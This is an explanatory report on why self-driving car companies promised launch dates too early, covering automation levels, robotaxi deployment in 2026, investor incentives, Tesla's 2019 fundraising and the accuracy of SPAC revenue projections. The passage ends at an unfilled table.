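# Why self-driving companies promised too early: money, hiring and optimism behind the dates

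## What was promised, what arrived, and who was paying

A self-driving vehicle uses software, cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. From about 2015, carmakers, technology companies and start-ups spent heavily on developing these vehicles, and many told the public when to expect them. Many of the dates fell around 2020 and 2021. When those years came, hardly anyone in the United States outside a few suburbs of Phoenix could hail a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driving it. In late 2026 Americans take several hundred thousand robotaxi rides a week, so the companies were right that the service was possible, but their dates were often many years too early.

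In this report, a dated claim is a public statement that a named capability or service will exist by a stated time. The date alone is rarely enough to check such a claim in this industry, because "self-driving" covers several quite different things.

### Levels, demonstrations and services

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels that engineers and regulators use to classify these vehicles. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 car can steer or control its speed. A Level 2 car does both, but the human has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as the surface streets of one city, and can bring itself to a safe stop without help. A Level 5 car,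 which nobody sells, would drive itself everywhere a person could.

The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to the short summary SAE International issued with the scale, the human watches the road up to Level 2, and the system does from Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

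The levels describe what a system is meant to do, not how well it does it, and SAE International (2021) intended them to inform rather than to set requirements. A prototype with an engineer at the wheel can count as Level 4 if its makers designed it to drive alone eventually, so "a Level 4 car by 2021" is a much weaker promise than "rides with nobody in the driver's seat by 2021". Where the human sits can also affect the level. When Tesla began its Austin pilot in June 2025, it put its supervisor in the passenger seat instead of the driver's seat. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, this moved the service to a higher level with new crash-reporting duties.

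For judging a date, the levels are less useful than a cruder distinction between a demonstration and a public service. In a demonstration, the company picks the route, the hour and the passenger. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, sent a blind man through Austin alone in one of its cars in October 2015. Waymo opened rides without a driver to the general public in Phoenix five years later. A car can complete a demonstration safely even if it is far more dangerous than a human driver. On the benchmark that Waymo uses for the cities it serves, human drivers have a crash with serious injury or worse about 0.21 times per million miles, or once in nearly five million miles. A car that had such crashes a thousand times as often would still get through a twenty-mile demonstration without one more than 99 times in 100.

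Many companies then offered rides with a safety monitor, an employee in the vehicle who can intervene. These rides are better evidence than a demonstration because they carry ordinary passengers on ordinary days. But the monitor catches mistakes that would show whether the car is ready to drive alone, and only a driverless service removes that protection.

Cars running without a driver still have people supporting them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state regulatory data to count 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026 that Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car in California, about four for every hundred rides. Tesla first moved its monitors into cars that followed behind and now relies on occasional remote control, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In the San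 Francisco Bay Area, employees drive the cars in the service Tesla calls Robotaxi, using driver-assistance software some of the time.

### What makes a date scorable

Nobody can judge whether a company met its target date unless the company defined the milestone. At a minimum, it has to say what the vehicle will do, where, for which customers, in what numbers, and whether an employee will be on board. If it leaves any of these open, it can meet the date by choosing the easiest interpretation.

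In 2018 Waymo repeatedly promised to launch a commercial driverless service by the end of the year. On 5 December it began charging fares in the Phoenix suburbs, but only to a few hundred people from its earlier trial, and with a person monitoring the car from the driver's seat. Waymo had met its deadline for a commercial service, but it didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, 22 months late.

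Claims from 2026 have the same weaknesses. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo planned to launch in 20 new cities that year and that Tesla's executives wanted seven new operating areas. Waymo then served six metropolitan areas. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it had reached 14 cities by September. If each metropolitan area counts as one city, Waymo had added eight of the planned 20 with four months left. Tesla's "operating area" could mean a whole region or a few suburbs.

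Waymo's target of one million weekly rides by the end of 2026, which appears in Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives*, is a better-formed claim because it has a number, a unit and a deadline. In mid-November, Waymo said it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target, since it would have to nearly double its weekly trips in six weeks.

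In July 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reported that a year later the service ran in only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often only in outlying districts. Musk had not defined "available", but his prediction was wrong under any reasonable definition.

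| Speaker | Date of claim | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume, in a ride service in 2021 | No such service. Argo AI, the developer that Ford and Volkswagen funded, shut in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers provided nearly all of them in 2021, the year Lyft sold its self-driving unit |
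| General Motors, to investors | November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| John Krafcik, Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, from 2020, enough for about a million trips a day | Just over half a million trips a week in November 2026 (Popa) |
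| Chris Urmson, Aurora | July 2021 | Driverless trucks in commercial service by the end of 2023 | First driverless loads, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of 2025 | A handful of cities in two states by July 2026 (Reuters) |

These are well-known misses, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Some were also worse than others. Aurora delivered something close to what it had described, less than a year and a half late, and Krafcik's figure was for what a fleet could carry, which is a weaker claim than a promise to carry it. Musk's row is one of a long series that includes his forecast, at a 2019 investor event, of a million robotaxis the following year. Some companies do meet their dates. In September 2024 Waymo said it would open in Austin and Atlanta in early 2025, and riders could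 use it in Austin that March and in Atlanta that June. But by then Waymo was repeating a service it already ran elsewhere, and it was forecasting only months ahead.

### Deployment in late 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had driven 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June, nearly nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Tesla passed one million unmonitored miles around the start of September and drove 558,000 in its best week up to late October. Waymo had averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter, seven times as many. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts that ratio with Musk's remark that the race "was never a real contest".

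On 2 December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not made clear whether monitored miles count towards the total. A Chinese car blogger, 常岩CY (2026), reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* that Tesla's public mileage counter was rising by about 230,000 miles a day, up from about 81,000 six weeks earlier. The older rate comes to roughly 564,000 miles a week, almost the same as Lambert's figure for unmonitored driving, so the counter probably tracks unmonitored miles. If so, Tesla now drives about 1.6 million driverless miles a week, and Waymo's lead in weekly distance has shrunk to roughly two and a half to one, though the Waymo figure dates from the spring.

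Mileage overstates how much a taxi service is used, because it includes miles driven without passengers. Waymo's "rider-only" miles include these too, since the term means only that there was no human driver. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had nobody aboard. Even so, Waymo provided 1.53 million rides in the state in September.

The limits on a Level 4 service can also tighten. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa reported that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market it serves, for the second time in a year. The rides had been running in early May, were paused in June and were running again in August.

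### Who was paying

Self-driving technology took years to develop, during which fares brought in little or nothing. Four kinds of funder covered the wages, and each had a different reason to care about the promised dates.

Venture investors buy shares in a young private company in the hope of selling them later for much more. They usually pay in instalments, so the company depends on its runway, the time it can operate before its cash runs out. A launch date beyond the end of the runway is awkward to show them, because someone else will have to put in more money before the first real revenue. Nuro, founded by two former Google engineers, took $940 million from SoftBank's Vision Fund in 2019 for a business that did not yet exist.

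A rich parent company can wait longer. Alphabet has funded Waymo since it was a Google project, though Waymo has also sold stakes to outsiders since 2020. But a subsidiary's managers have to justify their budget against everything else the parent could spend the money on, and the parent can stop funding them. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI in 2022, and GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the time it gave up.

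Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, so a change in the expected date affects the share price at once. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Tesla's shares traded at more than 166 times forecast earnings, far above other carmakers, because investors expected robotaxis and humanoid robots to become its main business. The day after executives spoke more cautiously about the robotaxi rollout, the shares were down 9.8%, which cut Tesla's market value by more than $140 billion. The executives were also presenting the whole quarter's results, so other news may have contributed to the drop. Kothari notes that Musk's own $1 trillion pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, which he can't meet just by promising them.

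Unlike investors, customers who paid in advance hold no shares that they could sell to a more hopeful buyer. Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in 2016. Owners who bought it got a Level 2 system that they must supervise, and in September 2026 Electrek observed that Tesla was still not letting them use what they had paid for. Promising a near date makes such an option easier to sell, and the buyer bears most of the cost if the company misses it.

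Some payers are both investors in and customers of the same self-driving companies. Uber has committed more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles. According to Electrek, about $2.5 billion of that is for shares in the companies and $7.5 billion is in promises to buy their vehicles. Uber also has its own dates to meet, including a San Francisco launch by late 2026.

### Three explanations of a wrong date

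Technical difficulty was a major cause of these misses. Software that could handle nearly every street scene still had to handle the rare ones, and there turned out to be many of them. Waymo's cars were driving into freeway work zones in November 2026, after more than 271 million miles. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why companies announced the dates they did. A company that understood how hard the problem was would have named a later year, or no year at all. Something else also led companies to promise too early, and there are three main candidates.

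One explanation is that the speaker sincerely believed the date and was mistaken, perhaps because a system that improves quickly at first looks as if it will keep improving quickly. If so, a company's private forecasts should be about as wrong as its public ones.

If speakers were deliberately overstating, the evidence would look different. They would privately expect a later date, or have no real expectation, and name an early one because it brings in money, staff or permits. Their private forecasts should then be later than their public ones, and they should be more careful in public wherever a false statement carries a penalty.

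The selection of optimists is easier to overlook because it can happen even when nobody lies and the profession as a whole is unbiased. Suppose a robotaxi will take ten years, and eleven teams give honest estimates of five years, six years, and so on up to fifteen. Their average is correct. But if investors fund the three teams with the shortest estimates, the public hears from companies that sincerely expect to need six years on average, and all of them will be late. Journalists who prefer to quote bold dates and engineers who prefer to work for companies that have them add to this effect.

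A single announcement can easily reflect investor selection, sincere optimism and deliberate exaggeration. A founder may get funding because she is more hopeful than her rivals, believe her own estimate of six years, and take another year off it for the pitch. Her private forecasts, if they survive, would show the year she removed, which is why records like Uber's internal forecasts are useful. They would not show how investors selected for optimism, because the teams that estimated fifteen years never got the money to announce anything.

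## How a near launch date raises a company's value

A company that sells shares to pay its engineers has a reason to exaggerate how soon it will launch, because investors pay much less for a business they will have to wait for.

### The arithmetic of delay

An investor who wants a 30% yearly return will pay $1 today for $1.30 a year from now. That 30% is the discount rate. Venture investors ask for rates this high mostly because many of the companies they back will fail, and the survivors have to make up the losses.

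Suppose a robotaxi company will be worth $10 billion at launch and will spend $0.5 billion a year until then. To find its value today, an investor divides each sum by 1.3 once for every year until it is paid or received, then subtracts the discounted spending from the discounted launch value.

| Billions of dollars | Launch in two years | Launch in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch value today | 10 ÷ 1.3² = 5.92 | 10 ÷ 1.3⁶ = 2.07 |
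| Spending today | 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68 | 0.38 + 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.18 + 0.13 + 0.10 = 1.32 |
| Company's value today | 5.24 | 0.75 |

The two companies have the same technology and the same market, but the one with the earlier date is worth seven times as much. Suppose each needs $0.5 billion for its first year. To raise it, a company has to sell about 9% of its shares if investors accept the two-year date, but 40% if they expect the launch to take six years. Even moving the launch from two years away to three takes $1.6 billion off the company's value today.

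The discount rate affects the result in a less obvious way.

| Discount rate | Launch in two years | Launch in six years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.40 billion | $3.47 billion | $3.93 billion |
| 20% | $6.18 billion | $1.69 billion | $4.49 billion |
| 30% | $5.24 billion | $0.75 billion | $4.49 billion |
| 40% | $4.49 billion | $0.24 billion | $4.25 billion |
| 50% | $3.89 billion | −$0.03 billion | $3.92 billion |

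The early date adds roughly $4 billion at every discount rate, but the project's value without it depends on the rate. At 10%, which is closer to what shareholders ask of a large listed company, the six-year project is worth nearly half as much as the two-year one. At 50%, its value is slightly negative, and nobody should fund it. A large company can therefore name a distant year and still have a project worth funding, while a start-up that does the same may have nothing of value to offer investors.

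The example assumes the business will be worth $10 billion whenever it launches. If a rival could take the market first, a late launch would be worth even less, so the company would gain more from naming an early date.

### Runway and the next funding round

Venture investors usually fund a company in rounds, often 18 months to two years apart, and decide at each round whether to continue. This limits their losses if the company fails, but it also makes some launch dates more useful to the company than others.

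If a start-up raises enough money in January 2018 to last 24 months, and finding new investors takes perhaps six months, the founders will be pitching again by the middle of 2019. The new investors will know whether a launch promised for early 2019 happened, but if the founders promised 2020, they can still offer test miles and demonstrations as signs of progress.

A promise to launch in 2024 would be even harder to disprove, but investors in 2018 would conclude that the company needs about three more rounds of funding before it earns anything. Each round creates new shares. If every round sells a fifth of the company, an investor who holds 10% now will hold 8% after one more round and 5.1% after three. The most attractive date is therefore shortly after the next round, because the company would need little extra money to reach it and nobody could check the promise before that round.

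The same reasoning applies at the next funding round, so a launch can stay about two years away for a long time without anyone planning a long deception. It is hard to know how often founders consciously choose dates this way, because they rarely publish their pitches.

A stock-market listing lets a company raise money from many more investors than a private funding round. Lyft and Uber both listed in 2019 while losing money on rides with human drivers. In *Are We There Yet* (2021), from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, the management scholar David Kirsch argued that the two companies needed a story about future profits to go public, and that driverless cars gave them one. Less than two years after listing, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in a deal that valued the unit at about $4 billion, little more than half its reported 2019 value. Companies that listed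 by merging with a SPAC, a shell company already on the stock market, could go further and show investors revenue projections for each year after the promised launch.

### Tesla in the spring of 2019

Tesla's 2019 fundraising is unusually well documented in public records. In its first-quarter letter (2019), Tesla reported a loss of $702 million. Its cash had fallen by $1.5 billion in three months, to $2.2 billion, mainly because it had repaid $920 million of debt and many cars were still on their way to buyers.

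Tesla announced its Autonomy Investor Day on 3 April 2019, three days after the quarter ended, and held it on 22 April. *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) reported Musk's promise that more than a million Teslas would have the technology to drive themselves by the middle of 2020, and that Tesla would switch it on at some point that year. Musk also said that robotaxis would start work in 2020 if regulators approved, and that each would earn about $30,000 a year in gross profit. Within two years, he said, Tesla would "probably" stop making cars with steering wheels. Tesla's shares fell 3.9% on the day of the event.

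Two days later Tesla published its results, and Musk told analysts there was "merit to the idea of raising capital". He had said several times in 2018 that Tesla would not need to raise any, according to Smith and Hull (2019, *Tesla Unable to Sustain Itself on Model 3, Will Raise $2 Billion*).

On 2 May, ten days after Autonomy Day, Tesla offered investors about $650 million of new shares and $1.35 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. Tesla's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019) shows that the company needed the money, because its short-term liabilities exceeded its short-term assets by nearly $1.6 billion at the end of March. The two sales would turn that shortfall into a surplus of about $0.3 billion.

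Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, two of the banks selling the securities, hosted a private call for investors the same day. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Tech Could Make Tesla $500 Billion Company, CEO Elon Musk Says* reported, citing two people on the call, that Musk said autonomy was fundamental to Tesla and key to reaching a market value of $500 billion. Electrek, citing CNBC, reported that he also described all of Tesla's existing businesses as merely a "backstop of value". Tesla was then worth about $42 billion, so he was describing a roughly twelvefold rise.

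The shares closed 4.3% higher that day, at $244.10 (International Business Times). Tesla then enlarged the offering to as much as $2.7 billion, and Musk raised his own share purchase from $10 million to $25 million (Krisher, 2019, *Musk doubles down on investment as Tesla raises capital goal*). Investors paid $243 for each new share.

Two weeks later Musk told Tesla's staff in an email that, at the first quarter's rate of spending, the company had about ten months to break even, Business Insider reported. The next day the shares fell 7.6% to $211.03, 13% below what the new shareholders had just paid. Fortune (2019) linked the fall to both the email and an analyst's warning about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

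The new money would last about ten months from the middle of May 2019, until March 2020. Musk had promised robotaxis for some time in 2020, close to when the money would run out, as the runway argument predicts.

Tesla had no driverless robotaxis at the end of 2020. Axios' *Tesla's long-shot robotaxi plan* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had predicted zero in reply to Musk's forecast. But Tesla's market value had passed $500 billion in November 2020. Musk's forecast about the share price came true within 19 months, years before Tesla had the service he said would raise it.

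### What the timing can prove

The private call is strong evidence that Musk used robotaxis to sell the offering, because he made the argument to likely buyers at an event arranged by the banks handling the sale. But the call doesn't show that he chose 2020 because Tesla was short of cash, or that he privately expected a later year.

The order of events could have an innocent explanation. In GuruFocus' *Tesla Inc to Host Autonomy Investor Day Transcript* (2019), Tesla's head of investor relations, Martin Viecha, opened the day by recalling that he had told executives at a meeting about three months earlier that self-driving was where investors' view of Tesla differed most from what he saw inside the company. Tesla had also just begun producing a new self-driving computer, so it had something to show. Musk had made a similar forecast in February, before the bad quarter was over, on a podcast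 run by the investment firm ARK Invest.

Musk's own purchase of shares doesn't show whether he believed his forecast. He already held about a fifth of Tesla, worth more than $8 billion, and the purchase increased his stake by only about 0.3%. That is too little to show deep conviction, and even if he had doubts, he could have spent that much to reassure other buyers.

It is also unclear how much the promise of robotaxis influenced investors. Tesla's shares fell after Autonomy Day and rose when the company announced the offering. Dan Ives, an analyst quoted by Smith and Hull, thought the offering was good news because it dealt with investors' worries about cash. Many investors may have bought shares because they thought Tesla was no longer likely to run out of money.

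The convertible notes suggest how a bold promise can help a company raise money even from sceptical investors. The banks were marketing them at 1.5% to 2% interest, while Tesla's ordinary bonds paid 5.3% and still traded at only 87.5 cents on the dollar. Lenders accepted the lower rate for a chance to profit if the shares rose by about 30% or more. That chance is worth something even to a lender who thinks the robotaxis will probably fail, if success would send the shares far higher.

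Tesla described itself more soberly in the prospectus for the share sale. The growth plans in its summary included new vehicles, factories and charging stations, but not a robotaxi service.

### Valuations that need defending

Investors who buy a company's shares at a high price expect the company to justify that price. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), the economist Michael Jensen called shares overvalued when managers could justify the price only by luck. He argued that if managers admit that their shares are overvalued, the price will fall and shareholders, analysts and employees will blame them. So managers are tempted to keep up appearances with risky acquisitions, expensive projects and eventually fraud.

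Jensen argued that the usual remedies for bad management fail when a company is overvalued. Paying managers in shares gives them more reason to protect the price. Hostile takeovers don't help either, because nobody profits from buying an overvalued company and bringing its price down. His main example was the energy company Enron. He guessed that it was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and argued that its managers destroyed the sound business while trying to defend the extra $40 billion.

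Promising a launch date is a much milder way to defend a share price, and it is easy to do. The promise gives shareholders a reason to wait, and they can't check it until the date arrives. Meanwhile, a high price lets the company raise money cheaply and makes the shares it gives employees worth more. Tesla raised about $12 billion from new shares in 2020, far more than in 2019, and gave up a much smaller part of the company for each dollar. This complicates Jensen's argument, because a company can use money raised at an inflated price to build a business that partly justifies that price.

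The best-known collapse of a self-driving valuation, Waymo's, was measured from an analysts' estimate to a reported sale price. The Robot Report (2020) described it as a loss of $170 billion in less than two years, from nearly $200 billion to $30 billion. The higher figure came from bank analysts estimating how much of Alphabet's share price Waymo could account for, and nobody had offered to pay it. Morgan Stanley's estimate in August 2018, for example, was $175 billion. The lower figure was the reported price when outside investors first bought into Waymo in 2020.

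Morgan Stanley's revised valuation of Waymo is better evidence of how launch dates affect a company's value. In September 2019 its analysts cut their 2018 estimate by 40%, to $105 billion, chiefly because they now expected commercial services to spread more slowly and safety drivers to stay in the cars for longer. Investors who bought into Waymo in February 2026 valued it at $126 billion, still less than the 2018 estimate, although by then it had a working service in several cities.

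In May 2019, while GM's subsidiary Cruise was still aiming to launch a robotaxi service that year, it raised $1.15 billion at a valuation of $19 billion, about a third of GM's market value. Eleven weeks later, in July, Cruise dropped the target. Its managers may have learned something in those weeks, but investors had paid before they heard of the delay. The missed date did little lasting harm to Cruise's valuation. In January 2021, new investors, including Microsoft, valued the company at $30 billion. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service less than four years later.

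Tesla has more value at stake than either company. In July 2026 its market value was $1.48 trillion, or 166 times forecast earnings of about $9 billion a year. At 30 times earnings, a generous price for a carmaker, it would be worth only about $270 billion. The remaining $1.2 trillion depended on businesses that barely existed, mostly robotaxis and humanoid robots. If investors discount those future profits at 10% a year, each year of delay should cut Tesla's value by about $110 billion.

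Musk has often drawn attention to Tesla's future businesses when its existing one was doing badly. In April 2023, with Tesla's margins under pressure, he was willing to sacrifice profits on cars for future driverless software (O'Kane and Trudell, 2023, *Elon Musk is willing to bet Tesla's profits on eventual 'tremendous economics'*). A year later, Tesla's quarterly profit had fallen 55%, and he told investors that anyone who doubted Tesla would solve autonomy should not own its shares (Confino, 2024, *On a crucial earnings call, Musk reminds the world Tesla is a tech company*). In January 2025, after another disappointing quarter, he spent little time on the results and promised an "epic" 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

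Musk also had a personal reason to worry about Tesla's share price. In its 2019 prospectus, Tesla warned that banks had lent him money against some of his shares and might force him to sell if the price fell far enough.

### The fall of July 2026

If near dates support a high share price, retreating from them should lower it. Tesla's results on 22 July 2026 look like a test of this. On the call with analysts, Musk said that Tesla had to be careful not to hurt anyone with its robotaxis. *Earnings at Musk's car company fall as research spending cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026) reports that executives did not say how many robotaxis would be on the road or how soon. Reuters reported the next morning that Tesla's shares had fallen 9.8%. By the close they were down 14.5%, a loss of about $215 billion in the company's value, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026).

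But Tesla reported a lot of other bad news at the same time. Sriram and Roy reported for Reuters that adjusted profit was 33 cents a share, against the 51 cents analysts expected, and that the profit margin on cars was also well below forecasts. Tesla had spent more cash than it brought in for the first time in over two years, though analysts had expected it to burn three times as much. According to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026), the chief financial officer also said capital spending would keep growing for two or three years and that Tesla was arranging to borrow up to $30 billion.

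The wider market fell too. The Nasdaq lost 2.15%, and Alphabet, which owns Waymo, lost 7%, The Motley Fool reported. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall from Tesla's leaves about 12 percentage points to attribute to news about Tesla itself. The true figure is probably lower, because Tesla's shares usually swing more than the index.

The timing of the fall in Tesla's shares helps only a little in separating the effect of the call from that of the results. The shares were down about 2.5% in evening trading after the results came out, and 4.1% when Veiga filed his story after the call. If the difference reflects what executives said, the call's immediate effect was less than two percentage points. But evening trading is light, and large investors may have waited until morning to react.

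Observers also disagreed about what had gone wrong on the call. Reuters emphasised a new caution. Fred Lambert argued in Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) crashes 12%, sheds $140B as Elon Musk's 'just trust me'* (2026) that Musk had repeated his old promises and that investors no longer believed them. *Tesla short sellers pocketed $4 billion as the stock plunged* (Tolomia, 2026) linked the stock's fall to the profit miss.

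Earlier results don't separate these explanations, because Tesla's shares have fallen after both bold and cautious talk:

- In April 2024 they rose more than 13% in evening trading after Musk's remarks about autonomy, but Tesla had also just brought forward its cheaper models.
- In July 2024 they fell 12% despite his talk of robots and driverless taxis, according to a report carried by the radio station Hit 96.7. Tesla had just posted its lowest profit margin in five years.
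- In July 2025 they fell 9% after poor results, although Musk had again made large promises about robotaxis, as CNN's Chris Isidore reported.
- In April 2026 they fell 3.7% when he tempered hopes for robotaxis and raised planned spending by $5 billion, according to Barchart (2026).

Tesla's shares fell 8.4% on 11 July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company would postpone the unveiling of its robotaxi from 8 August to October, according to *Tesla pushes back big robotaxi unveiling* (2024). Tesla had no results to report that day, so this fall is much stronger evidence than the one in July 2026 that a later robotaxi date can lower the share price. At a 30% discount rate, a two-month delay takes only about 4% off a company's value, even if the delayed business is its only one, so investors probably took the postponement as a sign of longer delays to come. Some may also have wanted to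 sell anyway, since the shares had risen for eleven trading days in a row.

### A million robotaxis in Musk's pay award

In its 2025 proxy statement, the document shareholders received before voting on Musk's pay package, Tesla divided the shares on offer into twelve instalments, each about 1% of the company. To earn an instalment, Musk has to reach both a market-value target and an operating target, such as the robotaxi target. The market-value targets rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion.

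Four of Musk's operating targets concern products: 20 million vehicles delivered in total, 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, one million humanoid robots delivered, and one million robotaxis in commercial operation. The robotaxi and subscription figures are averages over three months. The other eight targets are for yearly profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, starting at $50 billion. Musk can reach the operating targets in any order.

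A promise can help Musk meet only the award's market-value targets, and a brief jump in the share price won't be enough, because Tesla's average value over six months has to exceed each target. So the award gives him a reason both to keep investors hopeful for a long time and to deliver. It doesn't require him to deliver robotaxis in particular, since he could pair the first market-value target with any operating target. He might meet the subscription target first, as Tesla already had nearly 1.5 million subscriptions in July 2026.

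Musk once forecast a million robotaxis for 2020. In his 2025 award, Tesla's board treated that number as an ambitious goal and gave him ten years to reach it. The board had good reason to set a deadline he might meet, so its timetable may be a better guide to what Tesla's directors expected than his public forecasts were.

### Why missed dates did not end the practice

A company that keeps missing its launch dates should lose credibility with investors, and with it the benefit of announcing new dates. There is some evidence that this has happened to Tesla. Isidore observed in 2025 that Musk's promises no longer seemed to be enough for many investors, and Lambert made a stronger claim a year later. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Barclays analysts found many investors considered the robotaxi rollout slow. But Tesla was still worth well over a trillion dollars when Lambert wrote, seven years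 after the Autonomy Day.

The penalty is so slow partly because a date can raise the price even when investors doubt it. The company in the earlier example is worth $5.24 billion if it launches in two years and $0.75 billion if it takes six. An investor who gives the early date a 10% chance will value it at $1.2 billion. If an announcement raises that chance to 30%, the investor still thinks the date is probably wrong but now values the company at $2.1 billion, 75% more than before.

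If investors responded by adding two years to every date they heard, a company that expected to launch in two years would be valued as if it needed four, at about $2.4 billion, unless it exaggerated as much as everyone else. The economist Jeremy Stein described a similar problem in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In his model, managers inflate their current earnings even though investors know they do it and correct for it, because any manager who stopped would make their company look worse than it was.

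The people who set a company's share price also change, because shareholders who lose faith in the company can sell to people who still believe in it. The company can therefore disappoint one group of owners and find another. Sceptics can push the price down by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Tolomia reported that Tesla's short sellers stood to gain about $4.1 billion on 23 July 2026. But anyone who had shorted Tesla after its Autonomy Day and held on would have lost far more than they put in.

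Investors who believed Musk in 2019 and kept their new shares did very well, even though Tesla broke its promise and the robotaxis were years late. They paid $243 a share, or about $16 after adjusting for later share splits. Even after the fall of July 2026, the price was $319.69, nearly twenty times as much. Tesla's car business had grown enormously, and investors had kept raising their estimates of what the rest of the company was worth. Shareholders have nevertheless sued over Tesla's self-driving claims.

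A start-up has even less to fear from a damaged reputation. It may raise money only four or five times, often from different investors, and a record of honest dates helps only if the company survives until the next round. If its founders have six months of cash left and a truthful launch date would scare off the only investors they can find, they gain little from being believed five years later.

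## How accurate are the projections companies show investors?

Most start-ups keep their forecasts private. But several hundred companies, including the self-driving truck developers Embark and Aurora, went public by merging with a SPAC, most of them in 2020 and 2021. Many of these companies published revenue projections for years ahead, and accounting researchers have since compared those projections with the results.

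### How a SPAC merger works

A SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, has no business of its own when it sells shares to the public, usually at $10 each. It sets aside at least 85% of the money, and its founders, known as the sponsor, typically have 18 to 24 months to find a private company to merge with, according to *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023). The SPAC's shareholders vote on the merger, and any who dislike it can ask for their money back. The private company gets the remaining money, often with more from large investors who buy shares at the same time, and takes over the SPAC's place on the stock market. If the sponsor doesn't find a company in time, it must return the money.

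The sponsor usually gets a fifth of the SPAC's shares for almost nothing. Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million shares for $200 million and the sponsor holds another 5 million. If the merger closes and the price then halves to $5, public shareholders who kept their shares have lost $100 million, but the sponsor's shares are worth $25 million. If there is no merger, the sponsor's shares are worthless, so almost any merger is better for the sponsor than none. Dambra and colleagues cite a finding by Gahng, Ritter and Zhang that sponsors had gained an average of $51 million one year after their mergers.

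The private company's owners also gain from a high forecast, because it supports a higher price and leaves them with more of the merged company. The sponsor is supposed to check the forecast on behalf of the SPAC's shareholders, but it also needs them to approve the deal. During the boom it had another reason to be lenient, since hundreds of SPACs were looking for companies to buy and a rival might accept a forecast it had rejected.

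### Why these companies could publish forecasts

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, partly to stop investors from suing whenever a company missed a forecast. The Act created a safe harbor that shields a public company's forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products, from private lawsuits. To qualify, the company must identify a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, the company is protected unless investors can prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Critics called the safe harbor a "license to lie", because on a literal reading good enough warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker doesn't believe.

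When Congress created the safe harbor, it excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. Investors know little about a company that has never had to publish accounts. If its prospectus is misleading, they can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. American companies therefore rarely put forecasts in an IPO prospectus.

The Act also excluded "blank check" companies, but the legal definition covered only those selling very cheap shares, called penny stock. Most SPACs raised too much money to fall under it, even though they fit the ordinary meaning of the term. Their lawyers treated the deal as a merger involving an existing public company and so assumed that the safe harbor applied, but this was never certain. Dambra and colleagues quote John Coates, then an acting director at the Securities and Exchange Commission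 (SEC), the US market regulator, who pointed out in April 2021 that the exclusion for IPOs might also cover SPAC mergers.

### How many forecasts came true

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, by Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, is the broadest study of these forecasts and covers SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021. In 80% of the mergers, the company published at least one financial projection, and the projections extended nearly four years ahead on average. Ordinary public companies seldom forecast more than a year or two ahead, although the safe harbor protects them too.

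*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* covers 152 revenue forecasts that could be checked against reported revenue, and companies had met 35% of them. The paper's online appendix groups these forecasts by how far ahead the company was forecasting.

| Years ahead | Forecasts checked | Met or beaten |
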